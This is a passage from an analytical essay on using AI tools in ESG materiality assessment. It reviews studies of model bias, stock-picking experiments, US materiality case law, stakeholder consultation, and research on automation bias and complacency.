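| All eight topics | 2.29 | 2.84 | 2.29 | 2.38 | 3.52 |

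Li and Yu describe the tilt as uniform across models, but their table doesn't really support this. Its twelve models (the text says ten) have average ratings from 2.10 for GPT-4.1 to 3.62 for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5 matches the managers exactly, and on ecological impacts GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 all give lower ratings than the managers do. So an analyst has reason to expect inflated ratings for water from a tool that runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not from one that runs on GPT-5.

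The models' answers were more alike on other questions. All of them predicted that companies with good environmental and social performance would beat the market and those with poor performance would lag it. On a scale from −2 to +2, their answers averaged +1.19 for the good performers and −1.22 for the poor ones, compared with +0.57 and −0.70 for the managers. A third of the managers wouldn't accept any loss of return to improve a company's environmental and social performance, but no model ever gave that answer. Retail investors expected ESG portfolios to return 5.2% a year over ten years and the American market 7.1%. The models' estimates were 6.6% and 6.8%.

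For these return forecasts, Li and Yu report a spread (standard deviation) of 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points among the models, compared with 4 to 5 points among the investors. The difference is less striking than it looks, because the models' figure appears to be the spread between their averages, whereas the investors' figure is the spread between individual people. The study also has the equivalent of about a dozen model respondents, since with randomness turned down, 100 answers from one model are close to one answer repeated 100 times.

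The prompt also affected the rankings. When Li and Yu told four of OpenAI's older models to act as investors, the models gave environmental and social performance an average rank of 4.53 among six drivers of company value, where 1 is the most important. Without that instruction, the average was 3.60. An analyst who types a plain question into a chatbot may therefore get an answer that favours environmental and social performance more than the main results suggest.

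A rating of 2.84 is not necessarily wrong. The managers' 2.29 is an average of opinions, and the study doesn't compare either number with what later happened to any company. If water shortages end up costing drinks makers more than the managers expected, the higher ratings will have been closer to the truth. Showing an error would require testing whether models or managers better predicted the effects on cash flow or the cost of capital for the topics on which they differed. The study does establish that most of these models are poor at imitating portfolio managers. This matters much more to an investor trying to predict how other investors will react than to one trying to determine whether water is material.

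One result hints at a more serious problem, that moral reasons for ESG investing may raise the models' ratings of financial materiality. When the models were asked for the main reason to invest in ESG portfolios, 61% of their answers were that it is "the right thing to do", compared with 24% of the retail investors' answers. That reason has no bearing on whether a topic will affect a company's finances. If it raises the ratings, they partly reflect impact materiality without users knowing. Li and Yu asked about motives and materiality separately, so their data can't settle whether this happens.

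### Whether the tilt reaches analysts

Li and Yu also looked for the tilt in reports by sell-side analysts, who write research on shares for brokers' clients. They ran 32,516 reports from 2023 and 2024 through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI model wrote. Pangram flagged AI-written text in 105 reports by 59 of the 811 analysts. Li and Yu then compared each analyst's recommendations before and after their first flagged report.

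After that date, the companies that these analysts rated as a "buy" had an average MSCI ESG score of 4.52, up from 4.17. With ESG scores from another provider, LSEG, the increase was smaller and only weakly significant. Li and Yu also compared each recommendation with the median of other analysts covering the same company, while controlling for fixed differences between analysts, companies and time periods. On the five-step scale from strong sell to strong buy, the estimated change after adoption was

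−0.412 + 0.0788 × MSCI score.

The analysts became more optimistic only about companies that scored above about 5.2, and the median company in the sample scored 4.6. For that company, they became less optimistic by 0.05 of a step. For a company with a score of 6.5, near the top of the sample, they became more optimistic by 0.10, and for one with 2.0, near the bottom, less optimistic by 0.25. With MSCI's scores, then, the result reflects reduced optimism about low-scoring companies more than increased optimism about high-scoring ones. With LSEG's scores, the two are more balanced.

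All of this depends on the 105 reports that Pangram flagged. Li and Yu chose Pangram because it can keep its false-alarm rate on human-written texts to 0.5% or less. But 0.5% of the 32,516 reports is 163, which is more than it flagged in total. The true false-alarm rate must have been lower, but nobody knows by how much, and a good share of the 59 "adopters" may have written every word themselves.

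About 70% of the flagged reports discussed ESG topics, compared with 35.5% of the others. Li and Yu take this as a sign that AI models direct analysts' attention to sustainability. The difference could also arise because the stock phrases in sustainability prose make a detector more likely to classify it as AI writing.

The detector also misses a lot of AI use. An analyst who has a model summarise filings but writes the report herself counts as a non-user, and someone who has relied on a model for a year counts as a new adopter when an AI-written paragraph first appears in a report. Even perfect detection wouldn't establish cause. An analyst who moves into sustainability work might start drafting with AI and preferring high-scoring companies around the same time, and controls for fixed differences wouldn't account for that change. A firm could get much better evidence by giving a randomly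 chosen half of its analysts access to a model and comparing their recommendations with those of the other half.

### Stock picks with guidance and supervision

Besides listing errors, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk tested whether more human guidance improved the results. On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked the four AI services to score every company in the IBEX 35, Spain's main share index. They then simulated buying the five highest-scoring shares, betting against the five lowest, and holding these positions until the end of the month.

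They asked in three ways. The simple prompt requested scores and left the method to the model. The structured prompt specified 12 measures, such as the price-to-earnings ratio and recent news sentiment, along with their weights. In the supervised version, a person went through the structured answers and had the model correct arithmetic mistakes, stale data and misread ratios. The averages over the four services were:

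| | Simple prompt | Structured prompt | Structured prompt with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly return above the index | 0.35% | 2.24% | 3.04% |
| Information ratio (average monthly excess return divided by its standard deviation) | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Stocks correctly placed above or below the index | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the structured prompt. Supervision added 0.8 percentage points to the monthly return but didn't make the models better at telling winners from losers across all 35 shares. Their accuracy fell slightly for three of the four services and rose only for Gemini. The return can rise without better accuracy because it depends on only the ten shares at the extremes. But with only ten months of data, a few lucky picks could also explain the difference in returns.

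Supervision had an advantage that an ordinary review might lack, because the corrections could continue past the first trading day. The rules limited the reviewer to information from before the cutoff, but it is hard to forget how prices have moved since. The test also can't separate the reviewer's contribution from the benefit of making the model do the work again. The results do suggest that an analyst can gain a lot by specifying what the tool should look at, before anyone starts correcting individual answers.

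Models sometimes repeated errors after correcting them. In one exchange, a model corrected its figure for a company's return on equity, then went on calculating with the wrong one. An analyst who points out the missing plant should check that the score has changed, even if the model apologises. Errors became less common over the ten months as the companies updated their models, but all the main types still occurred in January 2026.

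### When several models agree

An analyst who distrusts one model might ask three, and feel reassured when all of them return "not material". With the invented tool in the previous section, one "not material" label left a 37% chance that water was material for a consumer staples company. If all three models have that tool's error rates and make their mistakes independently, three such labels reduce the chance to 3%, and the analyst can drop the topic.

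Now suppose that half of the topics each model misses are ones that all three miss, because the company's report doesn't mention them. The chance that water is material is then about 27% after all three have agreed, well above the 10% threshold. The two extra models have lowered that chance much less than she thinks.

Models seem to share some tendencies. Zhao and colleagues had human experts and four models from different companies (OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic) grade the reports that the five research tools wrote. The four models' scores were fairly well correlated with one another. But their average was higher than the experts' for every tool on all six criteria, and overall it was 7.2 out of 10, compared with the experts' 5.6. The models also rated the reports from Google's tool above those from OpenAI's, while the experts rated OpenAI's slightly higher. The experts may have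 been too harsh, but a user who saw only the models' grades would have taken their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Disagreement between models is more useful because it can help identify cases that a person should review.

These results all come from particular model versions, and newer versions don't always change the ratings in the same direction. In Li and Yu's survey, the average materiality rating fell from 3.62 for GPT-4 Turbo to 2.29 for GPT-5, but rose from 2.81 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 3.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a vendor switches models, the beverage company's label for water could change even if nothing changed at its plants. The user may not know about the switch. Perplexity, for instance, can send queries to different underlying models and doesn't disclose which one produced a given answer.

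## The argument for manual review in materiality assessment

Tools improve, so a case for manual review that rests on last year's error rates may not last long. A sturdier argument would hold even for a tool that never misread a table. It has four premises:

1. Whether a topic is material depends on facts about the particular company.
2. Some of those facts are in no document that the tool reads.
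3. Deciding whose interests count, and how much, is a value judgement.
4. Somebody has to be able to give reasons for the result.

If all four premises are true, a person who can consult the evidence and change the result should review a case before a company or investor decides it. The premises are plausible, but they support human involvement much more strongly at some steps of an assessment than at others.

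### Why American law rejects formulas

For decades, American courts and regulators have rejected attempts to replace case-by-case assessment of materiality with a simple test. Their decisions concern investors and financial information, so they apply to impact materiality only by analogy, but they still contain the best-developed reasoning on whether a number is enough to determine materiality.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) arose from a takeover. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and offered its own preferred shares and warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) for the rest. A TSC shareholder complained that the document recommending the deal left out important facts. An appeals court ruled for the shareholder without a trial, holding that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme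 Court thought this standard was too low, because companies afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote, meaning that the fact would significantly alter the "total mix" of information.

The Court put no number on "substantial likelihood". It called the objective facts merely a starting point. Someone then has to judge what a reasonable shareholder would infer from them, which is normally a job for the judge or jury at trial. The argument over the price of the deal shows why. TSC's shareholders were getting a premium over the market value of their shares, but its size depended on the prices used:

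| Prices used | Premium, preferred shares | Premium, common shares |
|---|---|---|
| November prices, warrants at their market price of $5.25 | 27% | 22% |
| November prices, warrants at $3.50 | 12% | 2% |
| Early October prices, warrants at $3.50 | 19% | 14% |

Shareholders could work out the top row from the document. The investment bank that assessed the offer had valued the warrants at about $3.50, since National was about to issue many more of them. The companies preferred October prices because, they said, news of the deal had already pushed up TSC's shares by November. The arithmetic is right in every row. The Court left for trial whether shareholders would have relied on the top row and whether the difference was material. A program could have produced the table in a second, but its calculations would not have helped answer those questions.

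By a common rule of thumb, accountants treated an error of less than 5% as immaterial unless something egregious lay behind it, such as theft by senior managers. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which gives the non-binding views of staff at the US securities regulator, the SEC, rejected exclusive reliance on this or any other percentage. The staff's example is a company that overstates its earnings per share by two cents, or 4%. Suppose it earned 50 cents, reported 52, and analysts had expected 51. The error would hide the company's failure to meet expectations. The staff list this among the circumstances that can make a small error material, along with turning a loss into a profit, hiding a breach of a loan agreement and raising managers' bonuses.

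Companies can also exploit a known cut-off. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* recounts a complaint by Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, that companies deliberately recorded errors just under a percentage ceiling and then called them immaterial. A sustainability screen has the same weakness. If the beverage company knows that a tool flags water use above a certain volume per litre of product, it can publish a group average that hides the figure for its plant in the dry basin.

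The SEC staff still had no objection to using the 5% rule as an initial step to support a preliminary assumption. Experts who discussed the bulletin 25 years later thought it had held up well, according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024), although one of them was its architect.

The third attempt at a formula was statistical. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), investors sued the maker of Zicam, a cold remedy that accounted for about 70% of the company's sales. The investors said that doctors had warned Matrixx that patients were losing their sense of smell after using Zicam, and that one researcher had seen ten such patients. Matrixx disclosed none of this while forecasting revenue growth of more than 50%, and later 80%. When a television programme covered the findings, the share price fell to $9.94, from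 $13.40 a few days earlier.

The Court unanimously rejected Matrixx's argument that reports of harm can't be material until there are enough of them to show a statistically significant risk. It reasoned that medical experts and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) act on weaker evidence, so reasonable investors might too. Whether such reports are material depends on their source, content and context. The Court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so it did not find that these reports were material.

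Statistical significance remains relevant but doesn't settle every case, according to vLex's *High Court Again Rejects Bright Line Rule For Pleading Materiality*. The FDA logged nearly 500,000 reports of harm in 2009, according to a passage of the opinion that the National Law Review quotes, and a report's existence alone doesn't make it material. A controversy alert that needs 20 news articles before it flags a company has much the same flaw as Matrixx's rule, because 20 copies of one agency story would trigger it but a letter from two hydrologists would not.

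This helps the case for a human reviewer less than it first appears to. The courts and the SEC staff were rejecting single tests that decide every case. They weren't considering a system that reads a company's whole file and weighs hundreds of facts together. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting standards, wrote in 1980 that no general standard could capture everything that enters into "an experienced human judgment", but it was comparing that judgement with percentage thresholds. A language model might well handle source, content and context better than a tired junior analyst.

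Fixed rules also have some advantages over judgement. The Supreme Court has said that a rule that treats one fact as always decisive will include too much or too little, which in a screen means false flags or missed topics. Human judgement produces both errors too, and they are harder to count. A manager with discretion can also explain away an error of 8% as immaterial. So the American cases are good evidence that each company has to be examined individually, but they don't establish that a person has to do it.

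### Facts that no document contains

Suppose a mining company wants to widen a road across the land where a nearby village buries its dead. The villagers have blocked the road twice, but the site manager recorded the blockades as weather delays. The nearest newspaper is a day's drive away, and the mine's complaints office has no record of the dispute because nobody in the village uses it. A tool analyses the annual report, the company's policies and three years of news, and returns "not material" for affected communities. The tool interpreted the text correctly, but its rating is wrong because those sources don't mention the dispute.

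The standards board quoted in the SEC bulletin made a version of this point in 1980: "materiality judgments can properly be made only by those who have all the facts". For the mine, someone could easily get the missing fact by visiting the village and asking. EFRAG suggests this kind of engagement, but a tool restricted to existing documents can't do it.

A rough calculation shows how much the visit could add. Nahrstedt found that 37.9% of companies judged affected communities material for 2024, the lowest share for any of the ten European topics. The share is presumably higher for mines, but this calculation uses 37.9% as the base rate. It also assumes, using invented rates, that the documents mention a serious problem at 40% of companies where the topic is material and at 5% of the others. If the documents mention no such problem, the odds that the topic is material are multiplied by 0.60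 / 0.95, and the probability falls from 38% to 28%.

Suppose a careful consultation turns up a serious complaint at 90% of companies where the topic is material and at 20% of the others. If it turns up none, the probability drops to just under 5%. That is below the 10% threshold used earlier, so the company could leave the topic out, which it couldn't have done based only on silence in the documents. If the consultation turns up the burial ground, the probability rises to 63%.

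An analyst at her desk doesn't know about the burial ground either, so manual review adds nothing here if it means a second reader going through the same files. Someone has to visit the site to collect the missing fact, and once that person has written up the visit, a tool can read the notes as well as anyone. Tools may also find things that people miss, for example by transcribing local radio in a language nobody at head office speaks or spotting a blocked road in satellite images.

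Consultation can fail too. The company usually chooses whom to invite, the interpreter may be on its payroll, and villagers who hope for jobs at the mine may keep quiet. Those who were afraid to complain in public may also be afraid to complain in the meeting. If so, complaints are missing from the documents and the meeting for the same reason, and the calculation above is too optimistic.

Researchers have not solved this problem. Huq and Mohammadrezaei (2025) reviewed 39 studies of materiality in sustainability reporting and found that researchers had developed the vast majority of measures without engaging stakeholders. A few had asked customers, small shareholders or community members directly. Pizzi and colleagues measured stakeholder engagement by counting "favourites" and retweets of companies' posts on Twitter. That method is cheap and covers thousands of companies, but it would record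 almost no engagement from a village with poor phone reception.

Some topics may not be on the tool's list. The European standards provide ten, and companies can add topics specific to their business. At the mine, one might be the people who pick through its waste heaps for ore. They are not employees or suppliers' workers, and many come from too far away to count as neighbours. According to Datamaran's *CSRD Double Materiality Trends in 2026*, which covers 300 companies, the share that reported at least one company-specific impact, risk or opportunity doubled in a year. Datamaran sells software for these assessments, and the share may have been very small to begin with, but the increase suggests that a fixed list leaves things out. A classifier limited to the ten standard topics can't add another, but a generative model can suggest one if asked, so this counts against particular designs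 more than against automation.

### Whose interests count

Once the tool has the village's account, it can estimate how many families use the burial ground and whether the company could move the road. But more data won't settle how much it should matter that 40 families would lose their ancestors' graves when the mine employs 2,000 people.

People with different interests weigh the same information differently without being mistaken. Huq and Mohammadrezaei describe an experiment by Reimsbach and colleagues with 129 capital market participants and 121 potential employees. The potential employees considered sustainability information more material than the capital market participants did. The capital market participants considered energy information more material than biodiversity information, while the potential employees made no clear distinction between the two.

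A formula can hide such choices. In a method by Hsu and colleagues, also from the review, managers score each issue on three factors and multiply them:

priority = share of stakeholders concerned × level of their concern × impact on strategic communication.

If the burial ground scores 1 out of 10 for the share of stakeholders, 10 for their concern and 2 for communication, multiplying the scores gives it a priority of 20. Recycling at head office might score 8, 3 and 4, for a priority of 96. The burial ground ranks lower mainly because the village is small, but also because the last factor measures importance to the company's communications rather than the severity of the harm. Hsu and colleagues then weight stakeholders' opinions against managers', and somebody has to choose those weights too. These choices are all value judgements, although the output looks like a measurement.

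But people can make value judgements once, in advance, and let a tool apply them. The 2023 European standards did something like this when they put severity ahead of likelihood for potential harm to human rights. Applying the same weights everywhere also has moral appeal, because a village in the Andes then gets the same treatment as one in Bavaria. The villagers didn't elect the analyst, and she has no special authority over their interests.

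This objection works well for cases that the people who set the weights had in mind, but badly for the burial ground if they were thinking of dust, noise and truck traffic. Someone has to notice that the case doesn't fit and decide whether to change the weights. Leaving that to a language model would still mean adopting somebody's values, and the models' average ratings in Li and Yu's survey suggest that those values may not be the investor's or the villagers'.

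### Giving reasons

If the villagers ask why the report doesn't mention them, a human reviewer can at least give a reason, such as "nobody has complained." That is a bad reason, but the villagers can rebut it with the dates of the two blockades, and the company can then correct its assessment. It couldn't do so if it had only a score from the tool to defend.

Tools can also produce reasons, and people often fail to give them. In 19 of the 241 reports for 2024, Nahrstedt couldn't tell for every topic whether the company had found an impact, a risk or an opportunity. That fell to 7 of 202 reports a year later. In *Reporting on double materiality assessment*, Vincent, Morlat and colleagues (2026) also saw reporting improve among 15 large French companies, but identified areas where companies still needed clearer guidance.

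A tool's reasons can be easier to test than a person's. If the tool's stated reason for labelling water immaterial is a survey that found plenty of groundwater, the analyst can remove the survey and run the assessment again. If the label doesn't change, the survey probably didn't produce it. She can't do this with a manager, because he will remember his first answer.

The premise therefore requires a person to check the reasons, adopt them and be able to withdraw them when someone shows that they are wrong, but the person doesn't have to write them. This argument is about responsibility more than the quality of the reasoning. It applies mainly to the final decision, so it doesn't justify having people copy figures out of PDFs.

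Stating the judgement openly may also improve decisions. In an experiment that Huq and Mohammadrezaei describe, Pratoomsuwan and Chiaravutthi gave 136 finance professionals an investment task. When the task included an explicit materiality assessment, a company's performance on immaterial topics no longer affected the professionals' investment judgements. This benefit comes from having a written assessment, regardless of who drafts it.

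### How good is human judgement?

The argument for manual review assumes that people are reasonably good at the parts of the assessment it gives them, but there is plenty of evidence that they are not. According to *Predictive Machine Learning in Assessing Materiality* (Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues, 2024), research finds companies' and auditors' materiality assessments "uncertain, discretionary, and subjective".

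Huq and Mohammadrezaei review several relevant studies. Green and Cheng gave 77 auditors from the largest accounting firms information that was either relevant or irrelevant to a client's strategy. The auditors didn't consistently distinguish between the two when they set materiality thresholds. Karim and colleagues asked 136 managers which of 24 items they would disclose voluntarily, and managers at larger companies chose more. Boiral and colleagues found that rating agencies interpret materiality inconsistently and use inconsistent processes to determine it.

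Companies also often change their conclusions about what is material. Between 2024 and 2025, about ten of the 202 companies that Nahrstedt followed added affected communities as a material topic and about nine dropped it. The total barely moved, but nearly one company in ten reversed its conclusion within a year. Datamaran found that 88% of companies changed the number of material impacts, risks and opportunities they disclosed. Some will have had good reasons, such as selling a business, but most probably did not.

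Professional ESG raters also disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings from six agencies and found pairwise correlations from 0.38 to 0.71. It attributed 56% of the divergence to measurement (agencies assessed the same attribute differently), 38% to scope (they included different attributes) and only 6% to weights. Ratings measure a company's performance, so this is only indirect evidence about materiality. It still casts some doubt on the premise about values, because if agencies disagreed mainly over how much each interest counts, weights should have explained more of the divergence. The choice of scope is partly a value judgement, but the largest share of the disagreement looks like ordinary measurement problems, which better tools might reduce.

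Self-interest also matters, because a company that assesses its own impacts decides whether its own harm is worth reporting. The site manager who wrote "weather delays", for example, may have a bonus that depends on the road.

None of this means that a consistent tool is automatically better. For any assessor,

average squared error = bias² + variance,

where bias is how far the scores are off on average and variance is how much they scatter. Suppose a fair severity score for the burial ground is 4 out of 5. Reviewers who average 4 with a standard deviation of 1 have an error of 1. A tool that always gives 2, because the documents barely mention the village, has no scatter at all and an error of 4. But a tool that always gives 3.5 has an error of 0.25 and beats the reviewers easily. Even averaging three independent reviewers would only bring theirs down to 0.33.

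Averaging doesn't remove self-interest. If the three reviewers all work for the mine and each shades the score down by a point, their error is 1.33. A tool's bias, however, affects everyone who uses it. If 50 investors use the same tool, all 50 miss the same village, whereas 50 inconsistent analysts would probably include a few who noticed it. The objection from human inconsistency is serious enough to rule out any general claim that people judge materiality better. Whether people or a tool do better depends on how biased that tool is, and the bias is likely to be large for facts outside the documents.

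### A model that predicts compliance

Svanberg and colleagues propose a way to assess materiality that avoids human discretion. They train a model to estimate the likelihood that a company fully complies with its environmental responsibilities, then use a method called SHAP to work out how much each piece of information contributed to the estimate. They explore whether these contributions can serve as a proxy for impact materiality under the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), a widely used set of reporting standards.

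SHAP splits a prediction into parts that add up:

prediction = average prediction + contribution of each input.

To find the contribution of water data, for instance, the method measures how much adding that data changes the prediction, and averages the change over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose the average company has a 70% chance of full compliance and the beverage company has 58%. Its water data might contribute −15 points, its waste data −2 and everything else +5. Water has by far the largest effect, so this approach would rank it as the most material topic.

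The proposal has advantages, since the same inputs always give the same answer, no manager can argue with it, and it covers topics the company didn't disclose as well as those it did. But the −15 only describes how the model reached its estimate and doesn't measure what happens to the neighbours. A bottler can comply fully with a permit that lets it drain the aquifer. If every company in the data manages water equally badly, water will contribute almost nothing to the differences between them, however many wells fail. When two inputs are correlated, such as water use and plant size, SHAP can also split the credit between them in a way that has little to do with cause.

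The value judgement has also moved to the design of the model, where somebody had to decide that full compliance was the right thing to predict and what counts as compliance in full. In the case of the mine, the model could give the burial ground weight only if it were among the inputs. A model like this could still help draw up a first list of topics, particularly for companies that disclose little.

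### The search for an outside test

One way to compare human and machine judgements of financial materiality would be to check both against later outcomes, such as stock returns. In *Corporate Sustainability: First Evidence on Materiality*, Khan, Serafeim and Yoon (2016) matched the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) lists of material topics for each industry by hand to companies' sustainability ratings. They found that companies with good ratings on material topics significantly outperformed those with poor ones, while good ratings on immaterial topics made no significant difference.

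This looked like proof that careful human selection can identify the topics that really matter. But it would also have supported automation, because SASB's lists are organized by industry, so anyone could have looked up a company's material topics from its industry code without reviewing the company.

In *Corporate Sustainability: A Model Uncertainty Analysis of Materiality*, Berchicci and King reproduce the 2016 estimate but conclude that it is a statistical artefact. Model uncertainty analysis examines how far a result depends on choices the researchers could reasonably have made differently, such as which other variables to control for. A finding that appears under one set of choices but disappears under most others is weak evidence, even if the calculations are correct. An investor would be unwise to rely on the 2016 result as proof that SASB's topics, or any analyst's, predict returns.

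Even if the finding had held up, it would have applied only to financial materiality, and only to averages across many companies. An outside test of impact materiality would need evidence of what happened to the people affected, which stock prices don't provide.

### Which steps the argument protects

The argument doesn't cover a whole assessment evenly. For the mine, it gives roughly this division of labour:

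| Step | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Searching reports, news and public registers | A tool | It can read far more than a person, in more languages |
| Extracting figures and passages | A tool, with checks | The answer is on the page, so anyone can verify it |
| Drafting the first list of topics | A tool, if people can add to it | The burial ground may be missing from every document |
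| Consulting affected people | People | The villagers have facts that nobody has written down |
| Judging severity | People, with the tool's evidence | The loss of the graves needs a value judgement about this case |
| Selecting the material topics | People | Someone has to give reasons and be able to change the result |

The case for having people conduct consultations is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on them having better judgement than a model. They only have to visit the affected villages and listen. Software could help translate interviews or sort a thousand written responses, but villagers have little reason to trust a chatbot from the company that wants their land.

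The argument for manual review is weaker for judging severity. People judge it inconsistently, and a tool that proposes a score may reduce the variation. The tool shouldn't determine the final score when the harm is unusual or the evidence comes mostly from conversations, because its documents and weights are both likely to suit such cases poorly. For common and well-measured impacts, such as emissions from a standard type of boiler, the case for a fresh human judgement every time is weak.

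People should make the final selection mainly because someone has to give reasons for it. Giving reasons doesn't require a long review of every topic. If the revised European rules let a company conclude straight away that a topic is evidently material, a person can adopt that conclusion in a minute. But a company gains little from human selection if it sends nobody to the village and has a manager sign the list, because the manager has no more information about the burial ground than the tool has.

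## Automation bias and complacency, and the evidence from finance

A manager who signs a list of material topics without reading it may trust the tool too much, have forty other lists to sign, or have good grounds for thinking that this one is right. The signature looks the same in each case, so we need to choose the terms for these situations carefully. The evidence below comes from studies of puzzle-solvers, retail investors, financial analysts and auditors. None tested sustainability analysts, so the results apply to them only by analogy.

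### Telling the problems apart

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than the evidence for it warrants. With the invented tool used earlier, a "not material" label should lower the probability that water is material for the beverage company from 72% to 37%. An analyst who sees the label and then puts the probability at 5% has treated it as about eleven times stronger evidence than it is. (The label's likelihood ratio was 0.22, and getting from 72% to 5% takes a ratio of 0.02.)

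Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. It concerns what the analyst does, whatever she believes. A check is worth making when

P(output is wrong) × P(check finds the error) × cost of the error > cost of the check.

Suppose a check takes one hour and finds half of the errors, and a missed topic does as much damage as 20 wasted hours. For a telecoms company, where the same label is wrong 2% of the time, the check saves an average of 0.2 hours, which is less than the hour it takes, so the analyst can skip it. For the beverage company, it saves an average of 3.7 hours, so skipping it is complacent.

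Automation bias and complacency can occur separately. An analyst shows automation bias without complacency if she opens every document behind the label, notices that none covers the plant in the dry basin, and still accepts the label because the tool "must have taken that into account". Another analyst is complacent if she knows that the label is wrong more than a third of the time but signs anyway because nobody has ever complained.

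Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number seen beforehand. If the tool proposes a severity of 2 for the burial ground, a reviewer who would have said 4 may settle on 3. A colleague's guess or last year's score could have the same effect, and anchoring can affect even a reviewer who distrusts the tool. A researcher can distinguish anchoring from automation bias by showing two groups the same number and telling only one group that it came from software.

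Information overload means having more material than one can process. If the tool finds forty accurate passages about water and the analyst has time to read only ten, she can reach the wrong conclusion even if she reads those ten carefully.

Justified trust means relying on the tool because there is good evidence that it is accurate enough for the decision. The analyst who skips the check on the telecoms company has justified trust only if someone has measured the 2%, and otherwise she is relying on luck.

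When an analyst has one day to review 200 files, it is hard to tell overload from complacency. Anyone in her position would check less than the error rate warrants. It seems fairer to call her complacent only if she spent time on checks that mattered less than the ones she skipped, and otherwise to attribute the complacency to the firm that set the deadline.

### Two kinds of error

An analyst makes an error of commission when she follows wrong output from a tool. Suppose the tool confuses the beverage company with a cocoa trader that has a similar name, and flags child labour on the trader's farms. If the analyst copies the flag into the assessment, she has made this error, and the company may report a topic that isn't material.

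An error of omission occurs when someone misses something because the tool didn't flag it. At the mine, the controversy screen flags nothing because no newspaper covered the blockades, so the analyst never looks at affected communities.

These two errors don't correspond neatly to false flags and missed topics, because either error can cause a missed topic. If the tool labels water "not material" and the analyst agrees, she has followed wrong output, which is an error of commission. If the tool lists only the topics it flags and leaves out water, and she overlooks it too, that is an error of omission. The difference matters because an explicit label at least gives her something to disagree with.

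Neither error proves bias on its own. Someone who relies on a tool that is right 98% of the time will repeat its mistakes in the other 2% of cases, and that may be the best anyone can do with the time available.

### Why agreement proves little

Suppose a tool labels 1,000 company-topic pairs and gets 900 right. Two analysts each agree with 900 of the labels. One overrides exactly the 100 wrong labels, so she makes no mistakes. The other overrides 100 labels at random, so on average he follows 90 wrong labels and overturns 90 correct ones, for 180 mistakes. Their agreement rates are identical, so someone has to know which labels were wrong to tell the two analysts apart.

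Even agreement with wrong advice can be a coincidence, as it was in a 2024 experiment described in the Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*. The Commission, a Canadian regulator, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, asked Canadians to divide a hypothetical $20,000 between shares, bonds and cash after seeing either a sound or an unsound suggestion. In the first wave, people deviated 14.5% less from the unsound suggestions than from the sound ones.

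The difference in cash allocations explained this. The unsound suggestions put 20% in cash and the sound ones 5%, and people like to hold about 20%, as a later group that received no advice confirmed. In a second wave, the unsound suggestions also put 5% in cash, and people deviated 74% less from the sound suggestions than from the unsound ones.

A good test of automation bias therefore needs a group that works without the tool and some cases in which the researchers know the tool's output is wrong.

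### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments that meet both conditions, with 1,372 participants in total. Participants attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation either way.

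In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. The table gives the share of all puzzles they solved, including those where they never opened the chat.

| | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
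| Study 3, no reward | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, with rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps reasoning about it. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

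The 80% figure overstates how much harm the assistant did. In the first study, when the assistant was wrong, participants opened the chat and followed its answer on about 42% of puzzles. But their accuracy on those puzzles was only 14 points lower than that of people with no assistant. So the assistant probably caused about a third of those mistakes, and people would probably have made the rest without it because the wrong answer was tempting. Shaw and Nave count all of them as surrender, but they didn't observe whether people checked the answer. Some may have thought about it and found the explanation convincing.

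Following the assistant wasn't necessarily foolish either. Someone who solves a share U of the puzzles alone, R when the assistant is right and W when it is wrong does better with the assistant if it is right more often than

(U − W) / (R − W).

In the first study this comes to 14.3 / 39.5, or 36%. The assistant was right about half the time, so people with access to it solved more puzzles overall than people without it, roughly 51% against 46%. (The formula assumes that they would rely on a better or worse assistant to the same extent.)

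Rewards and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people overrode the assistant's wrong answers from 20% to 42%. They helped people without the assistant even more, so the loss from a wrong assistant was 19 points with rewards and feedback and 12 points without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

With a 30-second limit, people followed wrong answers about as often as before (72% of the time, against 75%). But when they rejected one, they were less likely to find the right answer, partly because running out of time counted as a mistake. The limit seems to have made people less able to work out the answer, rather than more trusting of the answers they were given.

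The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an annotation experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a model's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. An analyst who has to fill in a form for every override faces a similar disincentive.

The puzzles differ from materiality assessment in ways that could shift the result in either direction. Anyone can check the price of the ball with a little arithmetic, but checking that water is immaterial might take a hydrological survey. On the other hand, an analyst with ten years in the drinks industry knows far more about her subject than most people know about puzzles like these.

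### Retail investors and financial advice

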